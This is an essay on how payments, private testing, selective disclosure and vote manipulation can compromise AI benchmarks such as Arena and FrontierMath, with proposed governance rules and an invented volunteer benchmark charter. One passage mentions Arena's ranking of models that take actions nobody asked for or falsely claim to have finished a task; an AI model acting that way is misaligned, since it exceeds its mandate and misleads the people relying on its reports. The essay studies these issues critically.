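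The argument from reputation holds only for favouritism that people are likely to discover. Suppose that favouring one customer would earn Arena an extra $5 million, and getting caught would cost it $100 million. Favouritism then pays if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. The chance might well be that low if the company only made a small change to how it filters suspicious votes. Rival customers can notice when a bad model suddenly comes first, but they would struggle to notice a good one moving from third to second.

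Outsiders could detect more if they had all the votes. In January 2026 LMArena reported releasing 145,000 comparisons as open data, about one for every 345 of its 50 million votes. The company may have good reasons to withhold the rest, since people type private things into chatbots. But outsiders can't use a sample the company selects to check whether it treated the other votes properly. The commitments also leave important terms, such as "sizable" and "key", vague, and they don't provide for an outside auditor.

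Arena can also keep all its promises and still give paying vendors an advantage. It tells customers that the service will help them find their models' weaknesses and improve the models. Suppose two vendors have equally good models, and only one pays to learn that voters dislike its model's long introductions. That vendor shortens them, and its next model wins more votes, even though Arena scores both vendors by the same method. The help may also make the model better for users, as Arena argues. Or it may only teach the vendor what Arena's voters like, and the leaderboard scores don't show which.

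Investors add a different kind of pressure. They valued Arena at 31 times its annualised revenue, so they expect it to grow a great deal, and much of that growth will have to come from selling more to vendors. Some investors also have interests in the market. Salesforce, for example, sells its own AI software.

Arena is meanwhile taking on work that depends more on its own judgement. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) quotes Arena's October announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use. Arena added a ranking for this that covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. These placings aren't evidence about favouritism either way, since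 some vendor has to come first. But Arena has to define what counts as an action nobody asked for, and a small change in that definition could reorder the list.

Nobody has shown that a payment changed a position on Arena's leaderboard, but Arena hasn't published enough for outsiders to rule it out.

### Which decisions a payer could influence

| Decision | FrontierMath and OpenAI | Arena and its customers |
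|---|---|---|
| What to test | OpenAI commissioned the problems, then a harder set | Customers' demand encourages new kinds of test |
| Who sees the data | OpenAI sees most problems and solutions, and can stop Epoch AI from sharing them | Customers get detailed analysis and samples of feedback, and the public gets selected datasets |
| Which models to test | Epoch AI decides | Arena decides, and promises to treat all public models alike |
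| How to score | Epoch AI decides | Visitors vote, and Arena filters the votes and calculates the ranking |
| What to publish | Epoch AI can publish any score | Arena decides, and vendors can also test unreleased models privately |
| What to say about the money | Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission at first | Arena decides |

Two terms of OpenAI's deal with Epoch AI for FrontierMath meet the definition of capture. Epoch AI would hardly have kept its sponsor's name secret, or given one vendor most of the solutions, if that vendor hadn't been paying. The secrecy ended within weeks, but OpenAI still has exclusive access to those solutions. OpenAI probably didn't control the results, though, since Epoch AI published a score of 11% for o3-mini after OpenAI had reported 32%.

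Taking OpenAI's money, and even letting OpenAI see the problems, was defensible because FrontierMath might not have existed without the funding, and a benchmark with one privileged vendor is better than none. But this argument doesn't justify the secrecy, because readers and contributors gained nothing from it.

Arena's customers have no known right to control any of the decisions in the table. Their influence comes from being able to leave, so it wouldn't appear in a contract, and Arena's staff might respond to it without being asked. This makes capture harder to establish at Arena than at FrontierMath, where Epoch AI could list OpenAI's rights on a page. On the public evidence, Arena has a serious conflict of interest, but the payments it receives don't prove capture on their own.

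## Privileged access and selective reporting

By March 2024, well before it began selling evaluations, Arena had published a policy for testing unreleased models. A vendor could put several versions of a model on the site under code names, see how visitors voted, and release the version that did best. This can favour a vendor even if it pays Arena nothing. Publishing only the favourable results is called selective disclosure, and it can make a score misleading even when every vote is honest.

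### From votes to scores

Arena calls each comparison of two answers a battle. Counting each model's wins would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β<sub>B</sub> − β<sub>A</sub>))

A program then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Arena rescales the strengths to look like chess ratings, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles.

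Suppose A wins 64 of its 100 battles with B, and B wins 64 of its 100 with C. Odds of 64 to 36, or about 1.78, correspond to a 100-point difference. Point differences add and odds multiply, so A should be 200 points above C and beat it with odds of about 3.16 (1.78 × 1.78), or 76% of the time. The method can predict this even if A and C have never met.

Arena's rankings are reliable only if each model's published score comes from an unselected sample of its battles, the kinds of question stay much the same, and a chain of battles connects every model to every other. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that Arena's practices undermine all three conditions.

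### Who could test in private

Singh, Nan and several of their co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena's leaderboard. Others are at universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. The paper discloses this and explains that the study began after Cohere noticed that one of its models was appearing in fewer battles than rival models. Because Cohere and Arena both have a stake, there is equally good reason to check the paper's numbers and Arena's reply.

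*The Leaderboard Illusion* covers 2 million battles and 243 models, but Arena removes private tests from the data it shares. To find them, the researchers visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. In 5,864 battles, they identified 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They found none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the vendor with 27 variants then released a model that took second place.

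Arena answered that any vendor could test as many variants as Arena's system could handle, and that big labs test more because they build more. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Arena didn't dispute the count of 27.

The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was secret. Arena publicly disclosed that it tested unreleased models. But in its reply, Arena promised that a future version of the policy would state explicitly that vendors could test several variants, so a small lab could have read the old version without realising that it could submit ten.

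### How much the best of ten gains

If a vendor tests ten variants and their scores follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 0.56 for two variants, 2.0 for 27, and 2.25 for 50. The gain therefore depends mostly on how widely the scores are spread.

Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain from picking the best variant at about 100 points with 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points with 20 in another. The first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants' scores, and the second about 27. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result is "entirely driven" by the spread the researchers chose. In Arena's own simulation, which used identical models and real voting data, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

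Arena's figure is about right for identical models, whose scores differ only by chance. After 3,000 votes, a model that wins half its battles has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. Counting ties would lower this a little. After 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's policy, the standard error is about 11 points. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten identical models would score about 15 points too high.

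Real variants differ, however. A vendor may train one to give shorter answers and another to be better at mathematics, and voters may prefer one of them. The first lift in the next table is the best of ten variants' gain during private testing, assuming 10 points of noise. The second is the gain that remains once enough new votes have eliminated the noise.

| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Lift during testing | Lift that remains |
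|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15 points | 0 points |
| 10 points | 22 points | 11 points |
| 30 points | 49 points | 44 points |
| 64 points | 100 points | 97 points |

So a gain of 100 points can't be mainly a statistical illusion. Nearly all of it would come from differences that voters could see, and new votes wouldn't remove it.

Cohere's tests on Arena give a rough idea of which row is realistic. Cohere submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, but a vendor that publishes only the higher of two such scores still benefits from luck. Arena now shows the range of ranks that each model's margin of error allows. Cohere also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

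If 38 points is a typical gap between two variants, the standard deviation of their scores is about 34 points, or about 30 after removing noise. The best of ten would gain roughly 50 points, most of which would last. This estimate comes from a single pair, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The spread would be wider for a vendor that deliberately tuned some variants to voters' tastes. Meta seems to have done this with the Llama 4 model it entered on the leaderboard, which differed from the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was a custom version optimised for human preference.

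The gain from noise fades only gradually. If a model's score is 15 points too high after 1,000 votes and the model then gets 2,000 more, the average of all 3,000 will still be about 5 points too high. Most people will have read about the model at its launch, when the error was largest. Arena could avoid this by counting only votes cast after the release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

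Arena doesn't consider the lasting part of the gain a problem. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping vendors find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. As with the evaluations Arena sells, this helps users in general only if they share the tastes of Arena's visitors.

Unequal testing also makes it harder to compare vendors. Suppose two equally good labs each have variants with the spread in the table's third row. The first lab tests ten and releases the favourite, while the second releases one without testing. On average, the first lab's model will be about 44 points ahead and win 56% of battles between the two models. It is the more popular model, but readers will probably conclude that the first lab is better at building models. They would need to know how many variants each lab tested to see that the extra testing could explain the lead.

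### What vendors learn from the votes

A vendor also learns from the questions visitors type. One that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. At the time of the study, a developer whose model ran on another company's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving that model. More variants also bring in more data. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

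Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Arena objected that the paper understated the share of open models, which Arena put at 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because the paper counts open-weight models (29.7%) separately from fully open-source ones (8.9%), which usually come with their training data or code as well. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

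The difference between individual companies is harder to justify. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of the sampled battles, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable. That is a reasonable way to run a website, but it also gives the leading vendors the most data they can use to stay ahead.

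Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model to find out how much such data helps. Each copy got the same amount of training, but with a different share of data from Arena battles. The language model GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
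|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, according to the paper, while the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, hardly changed. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show a gain of that size among human voters.

Arena is right about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation among existing models doesn't guarantee that training for one test helps equally on the other. Some of the gain may also have come from training on more ordinary conversations, whatever site they came from. Still, the data probably gives some advantage on Arena itself, because visitors repeat one another's prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared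 word for word in January.

Arena has since trained a program on millions of its votes to predict which answer people will prefer. This service, AutoEval, gives new models a provisional score in under an hour. Arena reports that it picks the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores differ by over 10 points, and suggests using it to shortlist models from a large pool before testing them on people. A vendor that did so could screen a hundred variants and submit three to the voters. Counting only the variants that appeared in battles would then miss the other 97.

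Volunteers may be happy with this exchange, since they can use expensive models for free. But someone who votes to help the public compare models also helps vendors tune them, and vendors with the most models on the site get the most help.

### Models that disappear

Arena also decides when to stop showing a model. It had listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that it had, without announcing it, almost stopped including 205 of the 243 models in battles. About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones were retired or inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary models. The gap is fairly small, and any site that adds models every week has to drop old ones.

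Removing models can distort scores because the questions visitors ask change over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but left in 2023 would keep a score from a time when hardly anyone wrote to it in Russian. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of questions, removing one model halfway through changed the order of all four. The researchers didn't show that this had happened on the real leaderboard, or that removals had split the models into groups with no battles linking them.

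### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena adopted some of the paper's recommendations. It now keeps a public list of retired models and has published the code that calculates its rankings. It had also promised that if a vendor tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Arena added a "preliminary" label in September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

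The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies this label to every model that Arena tested anonymously before release, even if the vendor tested only one, which is stricter than the promise. But the label now stays until there are "enough fresh votes", and the policy doesn't give a number.

Arena still allows the main practice that Singh and colleagues criticised. Vendors may test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is finished. If a model is already public, Arena won't stop its test and will publish the score. The policy doesn't require anyone to reveal how many variants a vendor tried or how the others scored. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) asked for a footnote beside the top model giving this information, and complained that Arena's first replies had avoided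 the subject.

Private tests can also take up much of the volunteers' time. Every battle must include at least one public model, but only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so up to 80% could involve an unreleased one. Arena shares conversations from these tests with the vendors to help them improve. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, limited the shared sample to 20% of the votes, but the current version sets no limit.

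The Llama 4 affair probably explains another rule. A vendor that wants a score for a model available only on Arena must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ.

The policy also claims that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the published data. But if that data still leaves out private tests, as it did in 2025, outsiders cannot count the variants tested privately.

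### Organised voting

A vendor's supporters could also distort a vote by recognising its model's answers and voting for them regardless of quality. Singh and colleagues didn't investigate this, but they cite earlier research in which small groups could do it cheaply. They also note that Arena tells vendors when a test begins and what the model's code name is, which could make organised voting easier.

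Arena's defences include bot detection and limits on votes from one internet address. In September 2025 it started removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. This should catch careless voters as well as organised ones, but an outsider can't tell how many honest votes it discards or dishonest ones it misses. A vendor's own staff can identify the model behind a code name more easily than the public can, so a project that relies on anonymous voting has to protect itself from both.

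### Credits, early access and platforms

Volunteers who run their own benchmarks can depend on vendors in less obvious ways, such as accepting free credits to cover the cost of testing closed models. A vendor might give a project enough credits for twenty attempts at each question, while the volunteers can afford only one attempt with a rival's model. In Leipzig, GPT-5.5 solved another 31 questions with extra attempts, so a difference in credits could put one of two equal models well ahead even if nobody falsified a result.

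Giving every model the same number of attempts fixes that problem, but credits still affect which models volunteers can afford to test. They also affect whether volunteers can repeat a failed run. A project without free credits may have to count a server crash as a wrong answer, as Epoch AI did with some of Grok 4's problems.

A tester who gets access to a model a week before its launch can publish results on launch day, when most people are reading about it. Other testers can only start that day. The vendor decides who gets this advantage, so an organiser who has just published an embarrassing result may worry about losing early access to the next model. That worry can lead the organiser to soften what they write, even if the vendor has made no threat and may not know about the change.

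Arena has its own reason to want early access. According to Willison, its visitors enjoy trying models before anyone else, so unreleased models help attract the volunteers whose votes Arena needs. LMArena presented early access as a benefit to both sides, because the community gets to influence which models companies release. That is true, but the appeal of unreleased models also means that a major vendor could make the site less attractive by withholding them.

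Volunteers who run evaluations on Kaggle depend on its owner, Google, for the platform and the choice of models. If Google added its own new Gemini model immediately and a rival's new model a month later, every leaderboard on the site would show Gemini without its newest competitor for that month. Volunteers can guard against this by keeping copies of their questions and a harness that works outside Kaggle, though they would then have to pay to use the models.

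### Which scores vendors publicise

Vendors can decide whether to mention a benchmark when they announce a model, however carefully volunteers run it. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were each used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, the AIME mathematics competition for 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases.

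The variety of benchmarks makes selective disclosure easy. Suppose two equally good models take 20 benchmarks, and chance decides which does better on each. Each model will win about ten. If each vendor announces only the benchmarks its model won, both can truthfully claim that their model beat the other on every benchmark they mention.

Baack and colleagues didn't see the scores that vendors left out, so they can't show how often vendors report selectively. Some of the variety in tests has innocent causes, since a model that handles speech needs different tests from one that writes code. They also looked only at announcements, and vendors often report more results in their system cards. The paper discloses that one of its three authors used to work at Google DeepMind. The evidence is strong that announcements are hard to compare, but it doesn't show how much of that is deliberate.

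Developers also write some of the tests they publicise. They had fully or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks and used them on their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. A developer may build a test because nobody else has measured something important, but it can also drop the test if a later model does badly. Volunteers who run a benchmark can publish that model's score anyway.

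Organisers may still have trouble getting attention for their benchmark. A benchmark becomes well known largely because vendors quote it, so organisers have a reason to build tests that vendors will want to quote. Vendors don't seem to require a benchmark to be accurate before they quote it. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam in these vendor announcements came after FutureHouse published its audit of the exam's wrong answers. Use of the exam was growing that year, so most mentions might have come in the second half of the year anyway, but the audit evidently didn't stop vendors from quoting it.

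## Rules that protect independence

Benchmark organisers get seemingly conflicting advice to hide the items so that models can't train on them, and to publish as much as possible so that outsiders can notice capture.

Much of the conflict disappears because the advice concerns different kinds of information. Item-level transparency means disclosing the questions and the answer key. Procedural transparency means disclosing how the organisers write, check and score the items, who pays them, who can read what, and who makes each decision. When FrontierMath launched, its sponsor could read the problems. The terms of the deal weren't public, although publishing them would not have revealed any of the problems.

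Some information is useful to readers but can also help vendors inflate their scores. Readers can use a list of question writers to judge their expertise, but vendors can use it to choose which papers to train on. Results for each item show where a model fails, but vendors can sometimes work out the answer key from them. Suppose every item has four options, and a vendor submits three versions of its model, one that always answers A, one B and one C. The vendor then knows every answer, because D must be correct wherever all three versions were wrong. Organisers should therefore give vendors only total scores while the items are in use.

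### How a benchmark loses its value

Esposito and Zhang set out a mathematical theory of this problem in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They divide a published score *s* into three parts:

*s* = *q* + *b* + *ε*/*B*

Here *q* is the AI model's true quality, *b* is any systematic bias and *ε* is random error. *B* is the benchmark's validity, which depends on how well its items separate the best AI models from one another. If *B* halves, the random error doubles.

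Each item adds to *B* in proportion to its weight in the test and to

φ(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where *θ* is the item's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best AI models, and *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become to models or their developers. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability match, because an item that every model solves can't separate them, and neither can one that no model solves. As models improve, only ever harder items are useful. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing an item climbs more and more steeply with its difficulty.

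From one year to the next, validity changes like this:

*B*<sub>next year</sub> = (1 − *δ*)*B*<sub>this year</sub> + *A*

The share lost, *δ*, grows as models improve, as items become predictable and when organisers publish the items. The amount gained, *A*, grows with investment, access to experts and the organisers' accountability, and when organisers publish their procedures.

Suppose a benchmark with secret items gains 10 units of validity a year and loses 20% of its current validity. Its validity settles at 50 units, where the yearly gain equals the yearly loss. If publishing the items raises the loss to 50%, validity settles at 20 units. If the organisers keep the items secret but make their procedures public, and this raises the yearly gain to 12 units while the loss stays at 20%, validity settles at 60 units.

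Esposito and Zhang find opposite effects for the two kinds of openness because they assume that published items become more predictable and that accountable organisers renew a test better, and then multiply the two effects. Contamination studies give good evidence for the first assumption, but the paper has no data on the second.

The theory also leaves out a benefit of publishing items. Outsiders can find mistakes in them, as FutureHouse did with Humanity's Last Exam. In the example, outside checkers would have to raise the yearly gain from 10 to 25 for publishing to break even. That is a large increase, but it might happen for a benchmark with many errors in its answer key.

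Esposito and Zhang also explain why companies write too few good items. Suppose a new set costs $100,000 and is worth a total of $500,000 to everyone who relies on the scores, but the company that writes it can collect only 15% of that value. The company would lose $25,000, so it doesn't write the set. This conclusion, too, rests on assumptions, namely that the company cares only about profit and can't collect the full value, but both are reasonable for a business. Volunteers may care about the set's value to everyone, but they rarely have $100,000 to spend on it. A benchmark company can collect more by selling services to vendors, as Arena does, but then it depends on the companies it ranks.

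The paper's only new data concern the cost of expertise. They come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation, and cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. Their premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the claim that difficult items are expensive. But micro1 sells expert labour and benefits if people believe it is scarce, and the study is still in preparation. The figures also describe paid work, so they don't show how many experts would write a question for free.

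### Five tests compared

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. They compare five tests, including HELM, a collection of language-model tests from Stanford University.

| Test | Questions | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Secret while in use | Published in detail | The College Board studies its own exam |
| US government face recognition tests | Secret, often even afterwards | Mostly published | Outsiders can't inspect the test images |
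| Scale AI's SEAL | Secret | Partly published | Scale AI also sells training data |
| Chatbot Arena | Supplied by visitors | Mostly published | Vendors have unequal access |
| HELM | Mostly published | Published in detail | Models can train on the questions |

The SAT is an encouraging precedent, but AI benchmarks are harder to protect because a vendor's servers receive every question, while a student remembers only a few after the exam. The evidence that SAT scores predict university grades comes from a report by the College Board, which runs the SAT. Publishing a study of your own test is useful because other people can criticise it, but the study still isn't independent.

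Truong and colleagues treat the formula that turns answers into a score as part of the content. They argue that vendors can exploit Arena's formula because everyone knows it. Hiding the formula would create a worse problem for a volunteer project, since whoever calculated the scores could quietly change it to help a friend. A better idea, from the research they review, is to announce two possible sets of weights and choose between them at random, so that vendors have to do well on both. A project could publish both sets in advance and draw one in public after the models have taken the test.

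The face recognition tests come closest to what Truong and colleagues recommend. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that sells no face recognition software, runs developers' programs on its own computers. According to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer can submit one program every four months, partly to limit how fast it can tune its software to the test. A program must not contact any server. If one tries, NIST stops all of that developer's tests and deletes its reports.

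Volunteers can copy the limit on submissions, but they can rarely copy the ban on outside connections, because vendors of closed language models don't hand over their models. NIST is now trying to extend its approach to other kinds of AI. Under its AI Technology Evaluation programme, outside groups can supply a task and unreleased data, and NIST tests models on them. According to NIST (2026), the programme started in July with three tests and results from a single model, and it will accept only a few more tests in its first phase. If the programme grows, a volunteer project could let a neutral host run the models, though the project would give up some control over its test items.

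### What contributors know and own

Before volunteers write anything, organisers should tell them who pays for the benchmark, who can read their items and what the organisers have promised to keep quiet. This prevents a repeat of what happened to the FrontierMath mathematicians, who found out too late to refuse. If the funding changes later, organisers should tell contributors before the new money arrives. They should also turn down any contract that forbids them to name a funder. Some funders and contributors will walk away, which will hurt a project short of both.

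Contributors can keep ownership of their test items and license them to the project for testing and for publication after the items are retired. The organisers then can't sell an item or give a vendor its answer without the contributor's permission. Contributors who have already signed away all their rights don't have this protection, even if they know about a deal. *The Benchmark Trap* calls for something similar, with community-led evaluations that benefit the people who do the work.

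An unlimited right to withdraw items, however, would let contributors manipulate scores. Suppose a model solves 300 of 500 items, and a contributor who wants it to do well withdraws 12 that it failed. Its score rises from 60% to 61.5%, although the answer key hasn't changed. Contributors should therefore be able to withdraw items only when the ownership, funding or use of the benchmark changes, and the organisers should recalculate every model's score afterwards. Withdrawal also can't remove a question from a server that has already received it.

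### Limits on money

Limiting each funder's share of a project's funding protects the project from having to please one funder to survive. Small projects can find this limit hard to meet. With a limit of 25%, a project offered $6,000 by one foundation has to raise $18,000 elsewhere before it can accept the full amount. Several vendors could also stay under the individual limit and still supply most of the money together, so vendors need a joint limit as well, which for cash is safest at zero.

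METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the companies building the most advanced models. Such a rule is therefore workable for at least one well-known organisation. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has described a looser rule, under which lab employees could supply less than half of the funding and senior decision-makers could supply none. The two statements may date from different times. Organisers can avoid this confusion by dating each version of their rules.

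METR uses a significant number of free tokens from AI companies. This weakens its independence from them, since a company could withdraw the tokens, but buying them might leave much less money for research. A project that uses free tokens should publish their value at list price and work out whether it could still test a company's models if that company stopped providing them.

Paying grants in advance also helps protect independence. A funder that pays monthly can stop after an embarrassing result, whereas one that has paid for the whole year can only decline to renew. A project that can't find four funders may be better protected by a single upfront grant than by a percentage limit it will have to break.

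### Equal access and complete results

Vendors should get the same notice of a test, the same number of attempts and their results at the same time. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* was free and open to developers worldwide, so small companies didn't have to outbid large ones to take part. Volunteers who treat vendors equally may lose early access to new models, because a vendor that offers a private preview usually wants something its rivals don't get. Equal treatment also can't make vendors equally able to use what they learn.

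Publishing every score keeps developers from hiding attempts. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* requires developers to let NIST publish their results under their names, so a vendor that submits ten versions will have ten public scores. Some vendors will refuse these terms, and if Arena adopted them, its visitors would probably see fewer unreleased models. Volunteers who test only models already on sale lose less from such refusals because they can pay for access like any other customer.

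Even a complete record can mislead if part of it is hard to find. NIST keeps all its reports, but its main page normally lists only each developer's two newest programs. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out an older program that works better. A benchmark should keep old scores in the same table as new ones. It should also announce each run before starting it, so that nobody can quietly drop a run that went badly.

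### Audits, closure and sale

Outside auditors can check whether the organisers followed their own rules. They should solve a sample of items and compare the published scores with the vendors' bills. If the bills show fourteen complete runs and the website lists twelve, the organisers have to explain the other two. An audit costs money and gives more people access to the items, and an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Changing auditors every two or three years helps reduce that incentive.

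Arena's growth from a student project into a company worth billions shows why a project should decide early who can sell it. The volunteers' items, votes and reputation may be worth a lot by the time a buyer appears, and the founders may be the only people with a legal claim to them. A rule could allow a transfer only to a nonprofit that accepts the same charter, and only after the contributors vote on it. This will deter investors, so a project that needs millions of dollars for computers might never raise the money.

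Organisers should also plan for the benchmark's closure. Nobody can check the scores of an abandoned benchmark if its items are still secret. If no successor takes over within a year, the organisers should publish the items, the answer key and the models' saved answers, because the items no longer need to be secret once nobody is running the test.

These rules rest on particular cases and on reasoning, since researchers haven't compared similar benchmarks with and without them.

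### Agreeing on the test before the result

Rules that stop organisers from cheating may not persuade the losers to accept a result. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) consider how opposed parties can come to rely on the same evidence. They call the necessary condition equipoise. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which Price directs, describes it in *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) as people who disagree, or are unsure what to do, committing to a shared process and accepting the outcome. Matias and Price's examples include truth commissions and the rules for allocating donated organs.

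Benchmark organizers can protect their independence by settling the harness, the number of attempts and the treatment of crashes before anyone knows who will win. OpenAI objected to ARC-AGI-3's harness after its own model had scored badly, so readers could see that OpenAI would gain from the change. If ARC Prize and the vendors had argued about discarded reasoning before the first run, neither side would have known which answer would favor it.

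Both vendors and people affected by AI should take part in that discussion. In one project HRDAG describes, members of the public read police records and found allegations of sexual assault that might otherwise have been filed as improper searches. A vendor and an engineer could agree on a list of categories and still miss a mistake like that.

Inviting vendors to comment also gives them a way to shape the rules. The organisers can limit this influence by accepting comments from anyone, publishing them all and deciding the rules themselves. They shouldn't need a vendor's consent to test its model.

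Matias and Price offer case studies and argument, but they did not test whether advance agreement makes people accept bad news, and they don't expect evaluations to settle every dispute. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) similarly found that adversarial collaborations, in which scholars who disagree run a study together, usually led to a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. It covered only scholars who had finished such a project, so it can't show how many collapse.

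### A charter for an invented benchmark

Imagine that 40 housing advisers want to test whether AI models give tenants correct advice. They write 500 questions with short answers that a program can mark, such as the number of days' notice a landlord must give. Their budget is $12,000 a year. All the figures here are invented.

Three volunteers serve as stewards, who run the project and write no items. Each of the other 37 writes 13 or 14 items and reviews 27.

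| Who | What they can read |
|---|---|
| Each writer | The items they wrote or reviewed |
| Each steward | A random third of the items, and the record of every run |
| Two outside auditors | 100 retired items, the record of runs, the vendors' bills and the bank statements |
| Each vendor | The questions sent to its own models, but not the answers |
| Everyone | Retired items, every score, the accounts, and all offers from vendors |

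To test a model, two stewards enter their passwords. A program then opens the full file, sends the questions and marks the replies, and no one sees the whole set. Each item has four readers: its writer, two reviewers and one steward. If each volunteer has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking everything they can read, the project loses about 10 items a year on average. If all 40 volunteers could read every item, it would lose about 91.

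Every year the stewards retire 100 of the 500 questions at random, publish them and replace them. A vendor tested in the first year has already received 400 of the second year's questions, so the website also gives a separate score for the 100 new ones, although that score has a standard error of about five points.

**Money.** No funder can supply more than 30% of the $12,000 budget, vendors can't give cash, and grants arrive before the year starts. A foundation gives $3,500, a university and an advisers' association give $3,000 each, and small donors give $2,500 in total. The stewards spend $5,000 on running models, $3,000 on 100 hours of a paid administrator's time, $2,000 on the audit and $500 on hosting. They keep $1,500 in reserve.

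**A vendor offers $5,000 in free credits.** At list price, the credits would make up 29% of the enlarged budget, which is within the limit on each funder. But the vendor has only two models on the list, and each costs $200 to run. The credits would save the project $400, about 3% of its budget, and the other $4,600 would pay for extra attempts that rival models don't get. The stewards decline the offer and publish it. If each run cost $26,000, as one of GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3, they might instead accept credits for the standard number of attempts and say so beside the score.

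Suppose a writer finds one of the questions on a forum and tells the administrator, knowing that the charter doesn't penalize honest mistakes. The stewards drop the item from every model's score, which they can do without rerunning the models because they saved the replies. They announce the leak within a week and check whether the writer's other items are online. If a writer's whole folder of 40 items leaked, a model that answered 95% of them correctly instead of 60% would gain 2.8 points. If more than 50 items leak, the stewards suspend the ranking until they have replaced them.

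**A founder joins a vendor.** The founder is one of the stewards and must tell the others as soon as serious job talks begin. The founder loses access and voting rights that day, and the website reports the move. Because the founder has seen the questions and answers for a third of the items, the project replaces all 167 of them over the next year instead of the usual 100. Until then, the new employer's models get a second score on the other 333 items. Each steward received a random third, so the retired items still give the auditors a fair sample.

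The project can be sold only if two-thirds of the contributors vote for the sale, and any contributor who votes no can withdraw their unpublished items. If the project runs no tests for a year and finds no successor, the administrator publishes everything.

### Whether the rules would exhaust the volunteers

The most practical objection to these rules is that people volunteered to write questions about housing, not to sit on committees. If an item takes two hours to write and each review takes half an hour, each writer spends about 40 hours in the first year and eight a year after that. The founder's departure raises that to about 13 hours for one year. A yearly meeting for everyone, the stewards' quarterly meetings and the conflict-of-interest forms add roughly 70 hours in total, which is almost a fifth of all the volunteers' time in an ordinary year.

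Some of the rules take hardly any time. Refusing all cash from vendors is quicker than debating each donation, and a program can publish every score without a meeting. Rules that require someone to judge each case take longer, so a small project should use plain bans and automatic publication wherever it can, even if they are sometimes too strict.

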